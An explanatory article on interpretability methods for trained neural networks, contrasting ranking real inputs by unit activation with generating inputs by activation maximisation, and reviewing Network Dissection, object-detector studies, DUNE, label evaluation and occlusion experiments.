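# Dataset-centric and network-centric methods for explaining what a trained neural network has learned

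## What is the difference between the two kinds of method?

Dataset-centric and network-centric methods are two ways to find out what a part of a trained neural network responds to. A dataset-centric method runs real data through the network and looks at the inputs that make the part respond most strongly. A network-centric method uses the trained network to generate an input, such as an image, that makes the part respond strongly. This step needs no data. The two names come from *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* by Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015). Researchers developed both approaches on image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into classes, and now also apply them to language models. Most of the controlled experiments that compare the two still use image classifiers.

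These methods are needed because nobody writes a neural network's inner workings by hand. An automatic training process set the roughly 60 million numbers in AlexNet, a well-known image classifier from 2012. Engineers can read every number and still not know what a given part in the middle of the network is for.

### Networks, units and activations

A neural network is a calculation that turns one list of numbers into another. An image classifier takes in the colour values of an image's pixels and puts out one score for each class, such as "gorilla" or "Egyptian cat". The calculation runs in stages, or layers, and each layer consists of many small calculators, the neurons. Hadji and Wildes (2018), in *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?*, give the usual form of a single neuron:

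h = F(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …)

Here x₁, x₂ and so on are the numbers from the previous layer. The weights w₁, w₂ and so on control how much each number counts, b is a small constant, and F is a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces every negative sum with zero. The result h is the neuron's activation for that input. Training adjusts the weights over many examples until the network's final scores are mostly right. After training, the weights stay fixed.

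Networks for images often use convolutional layers. A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights, called a filter, at every position in the image, so a pattern produces much the same response wherever it appears. The activations from one filter form a grid called a channel. The last convolutional layer in the network that Yosinski and colleagues studied, conv5, has 256 channels, each a 13 × 13 grid of activations.

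A unit is any one measurable part of a network: a neuron, a whole channel, or a direction in a layer. A channel has a grid of activations, which one first reduces to a single number, for example by taking the largest value. To measure a direction, one multiplies the activation of every neuron in the layer by a fixed number and adds up the results. *Probing the Probes* (2025), for instance, studies directions that stand for concepts such as "boat" and "horse".

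Network-centric methods also need the gradient, which lists how much the unit's activation would change for a very slight increase in each input number, taken one at a time. The gradient has as many entries as the input and points in the direction that increases the activation fastest. Training uses gradients to change the weights, but to generate an input, one keeps the weights fixed and changes the input instead, as *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) explains.

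### How the 2015 paper drew the line

Yosinski and colleagues introduced the two names while reviewing earlier work, and applied them only to attempts to interpret single units. They set apart studies that treat a layer as a whole, such as those that try to reconstruct an image from everything a layer has computed about it. Studying a whole layer makes sense because its neurons pass information on together and the contribution of each depends on the others. Later authors have used the two names more loosely. Hadji and Wildes, for example, also discuss the inversion of whole layers as a network-centric technique.

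The two kinds of method differ in what a researcher needs to use them. A dataset-centric method requires both the trained network and data to run through it. Yosinski and colleagues gave two examples. One is to display the training or test images that cause high or low activations in a unit. The other is Zeiler and Fergus's deconvolution technique, which highlights the portions of a particular image responsible for the unit's response. Deconvolution is dataset-centric even though it sends signals backwards through the network's own filters, because a real image must go through the network first.

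A network-centric method needs only the trained network. The standard example is in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, by Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009). They started from random pixels, computed the gradient of one unit's activation, moved the pixels a step in that direction, and repeated this until the activation barely rose. They called this activation maximisation.

A network-centric method uses only the trained network in the sense that it doesn't run data through the network at the time of explanation. The weights still depend on the training data, and Yosinski and colleagues argue that a classifier's weights hold a fair amount of information about how the training images look.

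The two kinds of method also need different access to the network. Ranking images by activation only requires running the network forwards and reading off the activation, so it works on almost any design. *Modeling Latent Attention Within Neural Networks* (2017), which adopts the 2015 distinction, describes this independence from the type of network as the main advantage of dataset-centric methods, though it notes that existing tools of both kinds were specific to particular architectures. Activation maximisation, a network-centric method, applies to any network in which one can compute the gradient with respect to the input, as Erhan and colleagues note.

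The vocabulary has shifted since 2015. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on the mechanisms inside networks, uses "highly activating data set examples" for the results of ranking and "feature synthesis" for generated inputs. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses "dataset search" and "activation maximization". Some visual analytics papers, such as *Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2018), use "network-centric" differently, for diagrams that show a network's structure.

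Sharkey and colleagues also note a limit of both kinds of method. Ranked examples and generated inputs help explain what causes a unit to activate, but finding out how the unit then affects the rest of the network, and so the output, requires other tools.

### The same maximum, over different sets of inputs

The two approaches have more in common than their names suggest. Write a(x) for the activation of a unit when the network receives the input x. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, put the ranking of images into a formula, which in this notation reads:

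x′ = arg max a(x), over all x in a finite set of images

("Arg max" means the input at which the activation is highest, as opposed to the height itself.) In their experiments the finite set consisted of images from outside the training data. Erhan and colleagues wrote down nearly the same thing:

x* = arg max a(x), over all x of a fixed length

"Length" means the geometric length of the list of pixel values. It must be bounded because otherwise one could often raise the activation just by making the pixel values more extreme. Erhan and colleagues arrived at their method from ranking. They first considered looking up the training or test examples with the highest activation, then remarked that they had restricted themselves "needlessly" to inputs that somebody had collected.

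The second search covers far more images than the first. Yosinski and colleagues used colour images of 227 × 227 pixels, or 154,587 numbers per image. If each number can take 256 values, the number of possible images has more than 370,000 digits. Any dataset contains only a tiny fraction of these. Szegedy and colleagues noted that the ranking method gives insight into how a network treats one part of the input distribution but leaves its behaviour everywhere else unexplained. But nearly all of the extra inputs are meaningless noise to a human, so a search over all of them may well end in noise.

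### A unit small enough to solve by hand

Suppose that a unit receives just two numbers and that its activation is a(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂. The dataset holds four inputs.

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Activation |
|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 7 |
| (2, 0) | 6 |
| (0, 1) | 4 |
| (1, 0) | 3 |

Ranking picks (1, 1), with an activation of 7.

Now search over all possible pairs. Without some restraint no best pair exists, because raising either number always raises the activation. One remedy is to subtract a penalty that grows with the size of the input, and Hadji and Wildes give an objective of this kind for image classifiers. With a penalty of half the squared length, the quantity to maximise is:

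3x₁ + 4x₂ − 0.5(x₁² + x₂²)

This changes at the rate 3 − x₁ as x₁ increases, and at the rate 4 − x₂ as x₂ increases. Both rates are zero at (3, 4), which is therefore the maximum. The activation there is 3 × 3 + 4 × 4 = 25. This input does not occur in the dataset, and its two numbers are the unit's weights. More generally, Erhan and colleagues point out that for a unit in the first layer, where the activation before any nonlinear function is a weighted sum, the best input of bounded size is always proportional to the weights.

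The activation of 25 depends on how strongly the search limits the size of the input. Doubling the penalty shrinks the answer to (1.5, 2), with an activation of 12.5. Erhan and colleagues used a fixed length instead of a penalty, and set it to the average length of the examples in their data. In the toy dataset that average is about 1.35, which gives roughly (0.81, 1.08) and an activation of 6.8, slightly less than the 7 that the real input (1, 1) achieves. The two coordinates of the answer are in the ratio 3 to 4 every time, and that ratio is what we learn about the unit from the search.

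In the top two real inputs, (1, 1) and (2, 0), x₁ is nonzero in both and x₂ in only one, so a reader could easily conclude that the unit depends mainly on x₁. In fact, x₂ has the larger weight. The real inputs are misleading because the dataset happens to contain a large x₁ and no large x₂. The generated input, (3, 4), does not depend on such gaps. But if neither number exceeds 2 in practice, the network will never receive (3, 4), and a researcher can learn more from the table about what the unit does in ordinary use.

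Deeper in a network, the generated input no longer has a simple link to a set of weights. A unit in a late layer has no fixed weights on the pixels, because its activation passes through many nonlinear steps, and the direction in which the activation rises fastest changes from image to image. There may also be several peaks, and the search is not guaranteed to find the highest. Much as one would expect from the toy case, Zhou and colleagues write that retrieval from a finite dataset may turn up only weak or unstable examples, while optimisation can produce strong activations from images that look like nothing in the natural world. They have a reason to stress the faults of both methods, since they are arguing for a third, but Yosinski and colleagues had already reported the second fault in 2015. Yosinski and colleagues wrote that, without any correction, the generated images tend to consist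 of extreme pixel values, fine repeating patterns and copies of small motifs with no overall structure.

### Three channels of an image classifier

Yosinski and colleagues also built software that shows both kinds of evidence on one screen. Their classifier was nearly identical to AlexNet and was trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs with 1,000 classes. The user selects a channel and sees the nine patches of training images that activate it most, the deconvolutions of those patches, and nine images generated by regularised gradient ascent, which alternates gradient steps with corrections against noise and extreme values. The software also shows the channel's live response to a webcam.

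All nine top patches for channel 151 of conv5 (conv5₁₅₁) show human faces. ImageNet has no face class, but many of its photographs contain faces, so the network had learned to use them as a clue to something else. The channel also responded to a cat's face in front of the webcam and to lions' faces in a photograph, so "human face detector", the label the top patches suggest, is too narrow. Further real inputs corrected the label, and the paper does not credit the generated images with revealing the problem.

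Channel conv5₂ shows the difference more clearly. It responds most strongly to dog faces, and its nine top patches contain no flowers, but it also responded to flowers printed on a blanket in the webcam picture. Someone who studied only the top nine patches and their deconvolutions would have missed this response, which the generated images partly show. If dog faces activate a channel more than flowers do, and the dataset contains enough dogs, flowers never reach the top nine, however many there are. The generated images start from different random images, so they have some chance of reaching different peaks in the channel's activation.

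The two kinds of evidence can also agree. Channel conv5₁₁₁ responded strongly to the cat's face, its top nine patches all show cats, and its generated images show catlike fur and ears. *Probing the Probes* reports similar agreement for directions that represent six concepts, based on comparing patterns in the generated images and real examples by eye.

The three channels are weak evidence of how often ranking misleads. Yosinski and colleagues chose them out of 256 to show what their software could do, and did not report how many other channels behave like conv5₂. They also pointed out the flowers in the generated images to readers who could already see the flowers on the blanket. They did not test whether a person with only the generated images would have thought of flowers.

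## How is a unit explained by ranking real data, and what does the ranking miss?

A method that keeps only the top-ranked examples can miss part of what a unit responds to, as with the flowers and channel conv5₂. How much this matters depends on how the researcher uses the ranking.

### From images to a label

The first step in ranking is to choose a probing dataset, a collection of real inputs that need not be the training set. The network processes each image once, and a program records the unit's activation. A channel produces a grid of activations, so the program can keep the largest value and its position. It then sorts the images by the recorded value and keeps the top k. There is no standard k, and studies have used 9, 15 and 60.

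The next step is to crop each image to the unit's receptive field, which is the only part of the image that a unit in a convolutional layer depends on. If every filter covers 3 × 3 positions and moves one position at a time, the receptive field is 3 × 3 pixels in the first layer, 5 × 5 in the second, and so on. Without the crop, a viewer shown a whole living room might not guess that the unit responds to the lamp. The crop still contains everything else in the receptive field, so it cannot separate features that usually occur together in real images.

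Finally, somebody has to look at the patches and say what they share. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), Zhou, Bau and colleagues had three raters independently look at each unit's top patches, write a short phrase and give a confidence score. The team kept the most common phrase, or the most confident one if the raters disagreed, and then asked raters whether that phrase was valid. In the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on photographs of scenes, 194 of 256 units passed this check.

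### Random directions also look meaningful

Szegedy and colleagues tested whether similarity among a unit's top-ranked patches shows that the unit stands for what they share. They ranked images both by single units and by random directions, which combine the layer's neurons using randomly chosen multipliers. They did this for AlexNet and for a small network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The top images for random directions seemed as closely related as those for single units. For instance, the top images for one random direction were digits with a straight upper stroke or a round lower stroke. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the meaning is in the layer as a whole rather than in its individual units.

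They judged the images by eye and printed only a few rows, so we can't tell from the experiment how coherent either set was. But the result isn't very surprising. A trained layer tends to produce similar activations for similar images. Any weighted sum of those activations will also be similar for similar images, so the top of almost any ranking will contain groups of similar images. A coherent top row is therefore weak evidence that training gave this particular unit a specific function. Showing that requires a score for how well a unit matches a concept, and the scores of random directions for comparison.

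### How Network Dissection scores a label

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) provided such a score in *Network Dissection*. They built a probing dataset called Broden, whose images are labelled with 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes. For most of the images, the labels mark which pixels show the concept.

For each unit, a program runs all the images through the network and finds a threshold that only the top 0.5% of the unit's activations exceed, counted over every position in every image. It enlarges each activation grid to the size of the image and marks the positions above the threshold. Call the marked area in image x M(x), and the area labelled with a concept L(x). The score is the intersection over union, or IoU:

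IoU = Σ |M(x) ∩ L(x)| / Σ |M(x) ∪ L(x)|

The numerator counts positions in both areas, and the denominator counts positions in at least one. The sums run over the images in the dataset that have at least one label of the same type as the concept, such as "object" or "texture". The unit's label is the concept with the highest IoU, and Bau, Zhou and colleagues call the unit a detector for that concept if the IoU exceeds 0.04.

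Here is a small example with three photographs of 100 positions each and the concept "airplane".

| Photograph | Marked by the unit | Labelled "airplane" | Both | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane on a runway | 8 | 12 | 6 | 14 |
| Kitchen | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Airplane in the sky | 0 | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| Total | 10 | 26 | 6 | 30 |

The IoU is 6/30, or 0.2. This is lower than the good match in the top photograph would suggest, because the score also counts the false response in the kitchen and, above all, the airplane that the unit missed.

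Bau, Zhou and colleagues checked the automatic labels against human judgement. Raters saw 15 images per unit, with the most strongly activating regions highlighted, and voted on whether a phrase described most of them. Among the units that people could interpret, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels in the last convolutional layer, compared with 91% of the human-written labels. In the first layer the figures were 37% and 82%, partly because Broden has few words for simple patterns. Some disagreements are hard to call errors, such as a unit in the fourth layer that people described as a "windows" detector and the program matched to a chequered texture.

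Bau, Zhou and colleagues then used the score to re-examine random directions. They replaced the 256 channels in the last convolutional layer of the scene-trained AlexNet with 256 random mixtures of those channels. The replacement was a rotation, which loses no information, so a suitably adjusted next layer could compute exactly what it had before. The number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%, which shows that individual units match nameable concepts much more often than random directions do.

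Szegedy and colleagues may still have seen what they reported. Zhou, Bau and colleagues found a random mixture whose top patches looked like a highly consistent set of heads, but whose IoU over the whole dataset was lower than that of the best single unit. Their comparison supports the worry that top patches can mislead, but it contradicts the conclusion about units. However, the test only counts concepts labeled in Broden, so a random direction that picks out something coherent but unlabeled scores nothing.

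### What an overlap of 9% supports

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) applied a revised method to VGG-16, a classifier with 13 convolutional layers, trained here to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. A second network outlined the concepts instead of human annotators, which extended the list to 1,825 concepts. The revised method also set the threshold at the top 1% of activations instead of the top 0.5%.

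The 512 units of the last convolutional layer matched 51 object classes, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours with an IoU of at least 4%. Several units often match the same concept. This network was trained without object labels. Its training labels included "airfield" and "hangar" but not "airplane", yet unit 150 matched airplanes with an IoU of 9.0%.

That is low partly because the unit always marks 1% of the total area, whatever the concept. A concept that fills more than a quarter of the area can't reach 4%, even if every marked position falls on it. For a small concept, 9% is well above chance. If airplanes also covered 1% of the area and the unit marked positions at random, the expected IoU would be about 0.5%. But in the 2017 study, the best bus and airplane units in more modern networks scored above 25%.

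The score also doesn't distinguish between a unit that marks many areas outside the concept and one that misses much of the concept. If airplanes cover 5% of the area, an IoU of 9% means that about half of what the unit marks is airplane, and that it marks a tenth of the airplane area. If airplanes cover only 0.2%, the same IoU means that a tenth of what the unit marks is airplane, and that it marks half of the airplane area. "Airplane" fairly describes what strongly activates the unit only in the first case. The 9% does support the claim that "airplane" fits better than any of the other 1,824 concepts on the list.

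Bau, Zhu and colleagues therefore ran a second test, on ImageNet photographs that the network had not been trained on. They used unit 150 alone as a classifier, calling an image an airplane if the unit's highest activation exceeded 23.4. The balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on airplanes and on everything else, was 85.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. This is much better evidence than the IoU that the unit responds more to airplanes than to other things. But airplanes are rare in ImageNet, making up two of the 1,000 classes. If the unit is equally accurate on both groups, about 14% of all the other images also exceed the threshold, and only about one in 85 images above it is an airplane.

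The researchers also tested whether the network relies on particular units to recognize a class. For the class "ski resort", the four most important units responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. When the researchers set these four to zero, the network's balanced accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%. Without the 20 most important units it fell to 53.5%, close to guessing, while accuracy over all scene classes hardly changed. Ranking images by how strongly they activate a unit can't show whether the network relies on that unit. The labels are at least plausible here, since a person would also look for snow and mountains in a ski resort.

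### Do "object detectors" detect objects?

The images that activate a unit most strongly can almost all belong to one category even if the unit is a poor detector of that category. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) examined this in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*. They ran about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs through AlexNet and kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly. For all of these images, not just the top-ranked ones, they recorded the activations of 233 channels in the last convolutional layer and about 5,000 units in the two layers after it.

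An earlier study had called a unit an object detector if more than 75% of the 60 images that activated it most showed the same thing. Gale and colleagues approximated this test with ImageNet's labels. One unit, fc6.1199, passed, with Monarch butterflies in 59 of its top 60 images. But the dataset contained 1,241 Monarchs. The unit's activation was zero for 72 of them, and its activations for the rest were spread over the whole range, with a mean of about 39 and a maximum of 95.

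Gale and colleagues stress that only 59 of the 1,241 butterflies, or 5%, rank above the cut-off for the top 60. This is weaker evidence against the unit than it seems, because at most 60 could. A better test is the share of a class's images that rank above the first image of anything else. The best unit in the study, another Monarch unit, scored only 8%. One odd photograph can sharply lower this score, but the results were similar when Gale and colleagues allowed 5% errors.

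They also looked for the threshold that best separates Monarch butterflies from other images, defined as the one with the largest gap between the share of Monarchs above it and the share of other images above it. For fc6.1199 the gap was large, at 0.82, but they report that more than 99% of the images above that threshold were not Monarchs. (Their other numbers imply at most about 98.7%, because at most 94% of the Monarchs, and therefore at most 12% of the other images, can be above the threshold.) The reason is again that Monarchs are rare, at about one image in 580. Even if only 1% of the other images were above the threshold, there would be nearly six false alarms for every Monarch in the dataset.

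Gale and colleagues then tested the unit with the highest Network Dissection score for "bus" in each of three other networks. On average, buses activated these units more than other images did, but none of the three reached the 75% criterion on ImageNet. This test is harder than the one that gave the units their labels. Network Dissection compares regions within images, whereas an ImageNet label names one thing in the whole photograph, so a unit that responds to rows of windows could score well in Network Dissection and badly on ImageNet.

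Gale and colleagues acknowledge that whether any of these units should be called an "object detector" is partly a question of terminology. Their data are compatible with those of Bau, Zhu and colleagues. The object, a butterfly or an airplane, raises the unit's activation, and for fc6.1199 the highest activations nearly always come from butterflies. But most butterflies cause only moderate activations, and at that level the activation is a poor indicator of whether the picture contains a butterfly. Gale and colleagues think the unit responds to some unknown feature that is more common in Monarchs than in other classes. This interpretation fits the data better than "Monarch detector", but nobody would infer it from the top 60 images.

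People viewed panels of 100 generated images per unit and judged whether the images had an object, animal or place in common. At least 80% of viewers said yes for only 4.3% of the channels in the last convolutional layer. For units in the same layer as fc6.1199, when viewers agreed on an object, that object matched the class of the unit's most activating real image in only 23% of cases.

### Looking below the top of the ranking

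The obvious remedy is to look at more of the ranking. Gale and colleagues plotted the activation for every image and showed Monarch images with zero, mean and maximum activation. Anyone with a ranked dataset can do the same without running the network again.

In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023), La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco observed that existing methods assigned labels from only the most extreme activations, and that a different threshold produced different labels. Their method sorts a unit's activations into several ranges and finds a separate label for each. A label can be a logical combination of concepts, such as "cat OR dog". Mu and Andreas had introduced such labels in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020), where a program searches for the formula with the highest IoU instead of the single best concept.

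Lower activations would be safe to ignore if they had little effect on the network's predictions. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) tested this by masking one range of activations at a time in the last layer before classification and recording how much the predictions changed. The results suggest that the network uses the whole range, but this doesn't mean that every part of it has a meaning of its own. The paper also applied the method to untrained networks with random weights, and it treats some of the labels as signs of "unspecialized activations", which are not linked to a specific behaviour and matter less.

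The fuller explanation is also longer, since five ranges with three concepts each give a unit 15 concepts. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024), Oikarinen and Weng complain that such an explanation is hard to understand, and there is some evidence that people struggle with long lists. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2022), Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues asked 125 people to work with explanations of a classifier's predictions. Participants recognised 72% of the relevant concepts in an image when the explanation had 8 concepts, and 57% when it had 32. Oikarinen and Weng instead propose a weighted sum, such as 3 × dog + 2 × cat, fitted to the whole range of activations at once. The weights can show that cats activate the unit, but less than dogs do.

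### Splitting units that have several meanings

A weighted sum describes a polysemantic unit, a unit that responds to several unrelated things, but doesn't split it into parts. Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *DUNE*, try to split it. They sort the usual top k pictures into groups according to the route through which each one activated the unit, rather than by appearance.

Each term of the weighted sum inside a unit is the contribution of one earlier unit. Suppose three earlier units respond to fur, ears and water, with weights of 2, 1 and 2. A picture of a dog that produces activations of 3, 2 and 0 gives contributions of 6, 2 and 0. A picture of an ocean that produces activations of 0, 0 and 3 gives contributions of 0, 0 and 6. Both pictures may rank near the top, even though no earlier unit contributes to both.

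DUNE computes such a list for each of the top k activations, scales all the lists to the same magnitude so that only the pattern counts, and groups them with a clustering algorithm that also determines the number of groups. Each group becomes a subunit. If an earlier unit contributes clearly more to some groups than to the others, its weight goes to those groups. Otherwise, all subunits receive an equal share of the weight. In the example, the dog subunit would get the weights 2, 1 and 0, and the ocean subunit 0, 0 and 2. A dog on a beach, with activations of 2, 1 and 2, gives the original unit 4 + 1 + 4 = 9, and the subunits 5 and 4. The subunits' values always add up exactly to the original unit's value, so the split doesn't change what the network computes.

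Bağcı and colleagues tested the method on the last layer of DINOv2, a vision model trained on unlabeled images. They used ImageNet's training images as the probing dataset, with two random positions per image. To measure whether one concept is enough to describe a unit, they scored how well the best single concept predicts the unit's activation across all the evaluation images, including those that activate it only weakly. The original units scored 10.5 and the subunits 34.1. The coherence of the top images, measured from the model's own activations, rose from 36 to 65.

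Several sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to represent a layer's activations with a few active components, were also trained for comparison. The best one scored 33.0 on the first measure, so DUNE's lead is small. The difference in classification accuracy is larger. Replacing the original activations with that autoencoder's reconstruction reduced the model's accuracy from 84.3% to 81.3%, while DUNE left it unchanged.

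DUNE still relies on ranking, so it can only find a group that is present in the top k. With a small k, it too would miss the flowers of conv5₂. Bağcı and colleagues note that a larger k includes weaker activations and potentially more concepts. Their good score on the full range of activations suggests that their k was large enough for many units, but the score is an average, so particular units may still have further meanings.

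### What the dataset does not contain

Looking further down the ranking can't reveal a picture that isn't in the dataset. *Toward Transparent AI* (2022), a survey of methods for studying the inside of networks, lists this and the quality of the labels as limits of every dataset-based method.

Ramaswamy and colleagues measured how much the choice of dataset affects a unit's label. They used Network Dissection to label 123 units of one scene classifier twice, once with ADE20k (19,733 images) and once with Pascal (10,103 images), both of which are parts of Broden. The two labels were very different for 60 of the units. Unit 239, for example, was labelled "pool-table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. Other pairs were close, such as "plant" and "potted-plant" for unit 9.

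Ramaswamy and colleagues found that a unit's score for the label from the other dataset was usually below the 0.04 cut-off. This is evidence against the explanation that unit 239, for example, is polysemantic and responds to both pool tables and horses. The researchers suspect that the labels disagree because the datasets contain different mixes of images. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of Pascal images and 0.5% of ADE20k images. The network was the same both times, so at least one label in each of these 60 pairs reflects the dataset as much as the unit.

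One recommendation is to choose a probing dataset that resembles the training data, which makes the labels more relevant to what the network normally does. This does not help when both datasets are missing the same kinds of examples.

A dataset can also contain pictures of a concept but have no label for it. Bau, Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a unit matching a concept outside Broden's list gets a poor score, however clear the concept is to a human. Oikarinen and Weng removed this restriction in *CLIP-Dissect* (2022), which uses a model trained on images and text to match words to pictures. The pictures need no annotation, so they can come from anywhere, and the words can come from any text. However, the quality of the labels now depends on how well that model matches them to the pictures.

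### Testing a label against all activations

Many of the remedies produce new labels, and someone has to check whether these labels are better. The usual check is to show people a unit's top images and ask whether the label fits. This repeats the original problem, because raters don't see the images that rank lower. If a unit responds only to dogs, for example, the label "animal" fits all its top images, so raters will approve it even though cats and horses leave the unit inactive.

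*Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025; also known as *Beyond Top Activations*) replaced this check with a correlation over the whole dataset, between the unit's activation on each image and whether the labelled concept is present. The correlation is 1 if the two rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 if there is no linear relation. The label "animal" now scores lower for each cat image that doesn't activate the unit.

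Testing a label is expensive because people have to say for every image whether the concept is there. Oikarinen and colleagues used ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, and with three raters per image, testing a single label would cost about $600. A random sample doesn't help much, because if a concept occurs in 50 of the 50,000 images, a sample of 90 will usually contain none of them. Instead, they used an image-and-text model to estimate where the concept might be present, and gave images with both a high estimate and a high activation a greater chance of selection. In the final calculation, they gave less weight to images that were more likely to be selected, which corrects for the uneven sampling. This cut the cost by a factor of about 30.

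The other difficulty was rater error, which was 13% in a trial with known answers. At that rate, a concept present in one image in a thousand would get far more false sightings than real ones. Oikarinen and colleagues combined the ratings with a prior estimate of how likely the concept was to be present, so that a single "yes" for an unlikely image didn't count as proof. This cut the number of ratings needed by another factor of five.

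They then compared five labelling methods on 100 random units in each of two ImageNet classifiers, a convolutional network (ResNet-50) and a vision transformer (ViT-B-16). This produced 1,000 labels. Each was tested on 90 images with two raters per image, at a total cost of $720. Each method had to describe a unit with a single concept or description.

| Method | How it arrives at a label | Average correlation |
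|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | Fits concepts to all activations | 0.19 |
| CLIP-Dissect | Matches words to images with an image-and-text model | 0.16 |
| MAIA | A language model inspects, edits and generates images | 0.12 |
| INVERT | Picks the class label that best separates high from low activations | 0.12 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | Language models describe the top images | 0.12 |

The winning method was the only one designed to fit the entire range of activations. Oikarinen and colleagues think that the two methods based on large language models did worse partly because they concentrate on the top images and so produce labels that are too specific for the rest. This supports the case against relying on top examples, but not conclusively, because the methods differ in many other ways and two of the researchers, Oikarinen and Weng, had invented the two that came first. On ResNet-50,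 when the prior did not come from the automatic model, Linear Explanations led Describe-and-Dissect by only 0.178 to 0.158, with a standard error of just over 0.01 on each.

The more important result may be that all the correlations are low. Even the best short label left most of a unit's behaviour unexplained. A correlation of 0.19 means that the label accounts for about 4% of the variation in the unit's activation. Rater errors probably lower the figure, and a yes-or-no concept can't predict the exact strength of a response. The units also came from late layers of two ImageNet classifiers, where many may be polysemantic. Oikarinen and colleagues expect labels based on top images to do better on sparse autoencoder features, which tend to have fewer meanings.

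## How is a real input reduced to the part that a unit responds to?

The images that activate a unit most strongly usually have many things in common. If they all show dogs, nearly all of them also show eyes, fur, snouts and whole faces, and any of these could be what activates the unit. Ranking images by activation can separate eyes from fur only if the dataset, however large, includes images of each without the other.

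A researcher can make an example that the dataset lacks by removing one part of a real picture that strongly activates the unit. The researcher then measures the activation again. If removing an animal's fur, for example, doesn't change the activation, the unit's response to that picture didn't depend on the fur. Hadji and Wildes class this approach as dataset-centric.

### Removing segments until the classification fails

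Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, simplified photographs in this way. Their network had the same design as AlexNet and had learned to recognise 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and art galleries, from 2.4 million photographs. The procedure starts from a photograph that the network classifies correctly:

1. Divide the photograph into segments.
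2. Remove each segment in turn, putting it back before trying the next, and record how far the score for the correct class falls.
3. Permanently remove the segment whose loss lowers the score least.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the remaining segments until the network gets the class wrong.

The minimal image is the last version that the network still classifies correctly. Finding it for a photograph with 50 segments takes at most 50 + 49 + … + 1 = 1,275 runs through the network.

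With automatically drawn segments, the minimal images of bedrooms usually still contained the bed, and those of art galleries usually contained the paintings. To quantify this, Zhou and colleagues repeated the procedure on photographs in which people had outlined the objects.

| Scene | Objects left in the minimal image (share of cases) |
|---|---|
| Bedroom | Bed (87%), wall (28%), window (21%) |
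| Art gallery | Paintings (81%), pictures (58%) |
| Amusement park | Carousel (75%), ride (64%), roller coaster (50%) |
| Bookstore | Bookcase (96%), books (68%), shelves (67%) |

Bedroom photographs are the clearest example of what removing parts of an image adds to ranking whole images. Almost all of them include a wall, so the top-ranked ones would suggest walls about as strongly as beds. When parts were removed, the network could usually still recognize a bedroom without the wall, but rarely without the bed.

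These results concern the score for a class. For a unit in the middle of the network, one could track the unit's activation instead and stop when it falls to, say, half its original value.

A minimal image shows enough to cause the response, but other features may also cause it. Suppose a unit has a response of 6 to eyes and 5 to fur, and its activation is the larger of the two. Removing the fur from a picture of a dog doesn't change the activation, so the simplification removes it early, and the minimal image shows only the eyes. Yet a picture of a furry back with no eyes would still give an activation of 5. To find such alternatives, a researcher has to simplify many different pictures, including some without eyes.

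### Sliding an occluder over the image

For units inside the network, Zhou and colleagues covered small parts of the image instead. They selected the photographs that most activated a unit from a collection of about 200,000. They made about 5,000 copies of each photograph and covered a different spot in each copy with an 11-by-11-pixel patch of random pixels, placing the spots on a grid 3 pixels apart. The change in activation at each spot gives a map of the parts of that photograph that affect the unit. To get a single map for the unit, they centred each photograph's map on the position of the highest activation and averaged the maps.

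The average map shows how much of its receptive field the unit uses. In the following table, layers whose names start with "conv" are convolutional, and those whose names start with "pool" are pooling layers, which keep only the largest activation in each small neighbourhood of a channel's grid. Each figure is the side length of a square, in pixels.

| Layer | Theoretical size | Measured, scene network | Measured, ImageNet network |
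|---|---|---|---|
| pool1 | 19 | 17.8 | 17.9 |
| pool2 | 67 | 37.4 | 36.7 |
| conv3 | 99 | 52.1 | 51.1 |
| conv4 | 131 | 60.0 | 60.4 |
| pool5 | 195 | 72.0 | 70.3 |

In pool5, a square 72 pixels on a side covers only about 14% of the area of the theoretical receptive field, so cropping a top-activating image to the theoretical field keeps much that hardly affects the unit. The two networks learned different tasks but have nearly the same measured sizes, which suggests that much of the effect comes from the network's design. Pixels near the centre of the field reach the unit by more routes than pixels at the edge. With two layers of filters that are each three pixels wide, for example, the middle pixel has three routes and an outermost pixel has one. Measured sizes vary around the average from unit to unit, with a standard deviation of about 20 pixels in pool5.

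Zhou and colleagues used the measured fields to cut out the relevant region of each top image, and showed these regions to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. For each unit, a worker saw 60 regions, named what they had in common, marked the ones that didn't fit, and put the name in one of six categories, from simple elements and colours to whole scenes. In every layer, around 60% of the units had a name that fitted at least 75% of their regions. Later layers had more units for objects and fewer for colours and simple elements. In pool5 of the scene network, 141 of the 256 units detected objects by the 75% standard, including 15 for buildings, nine for people and six for different types of lamp.

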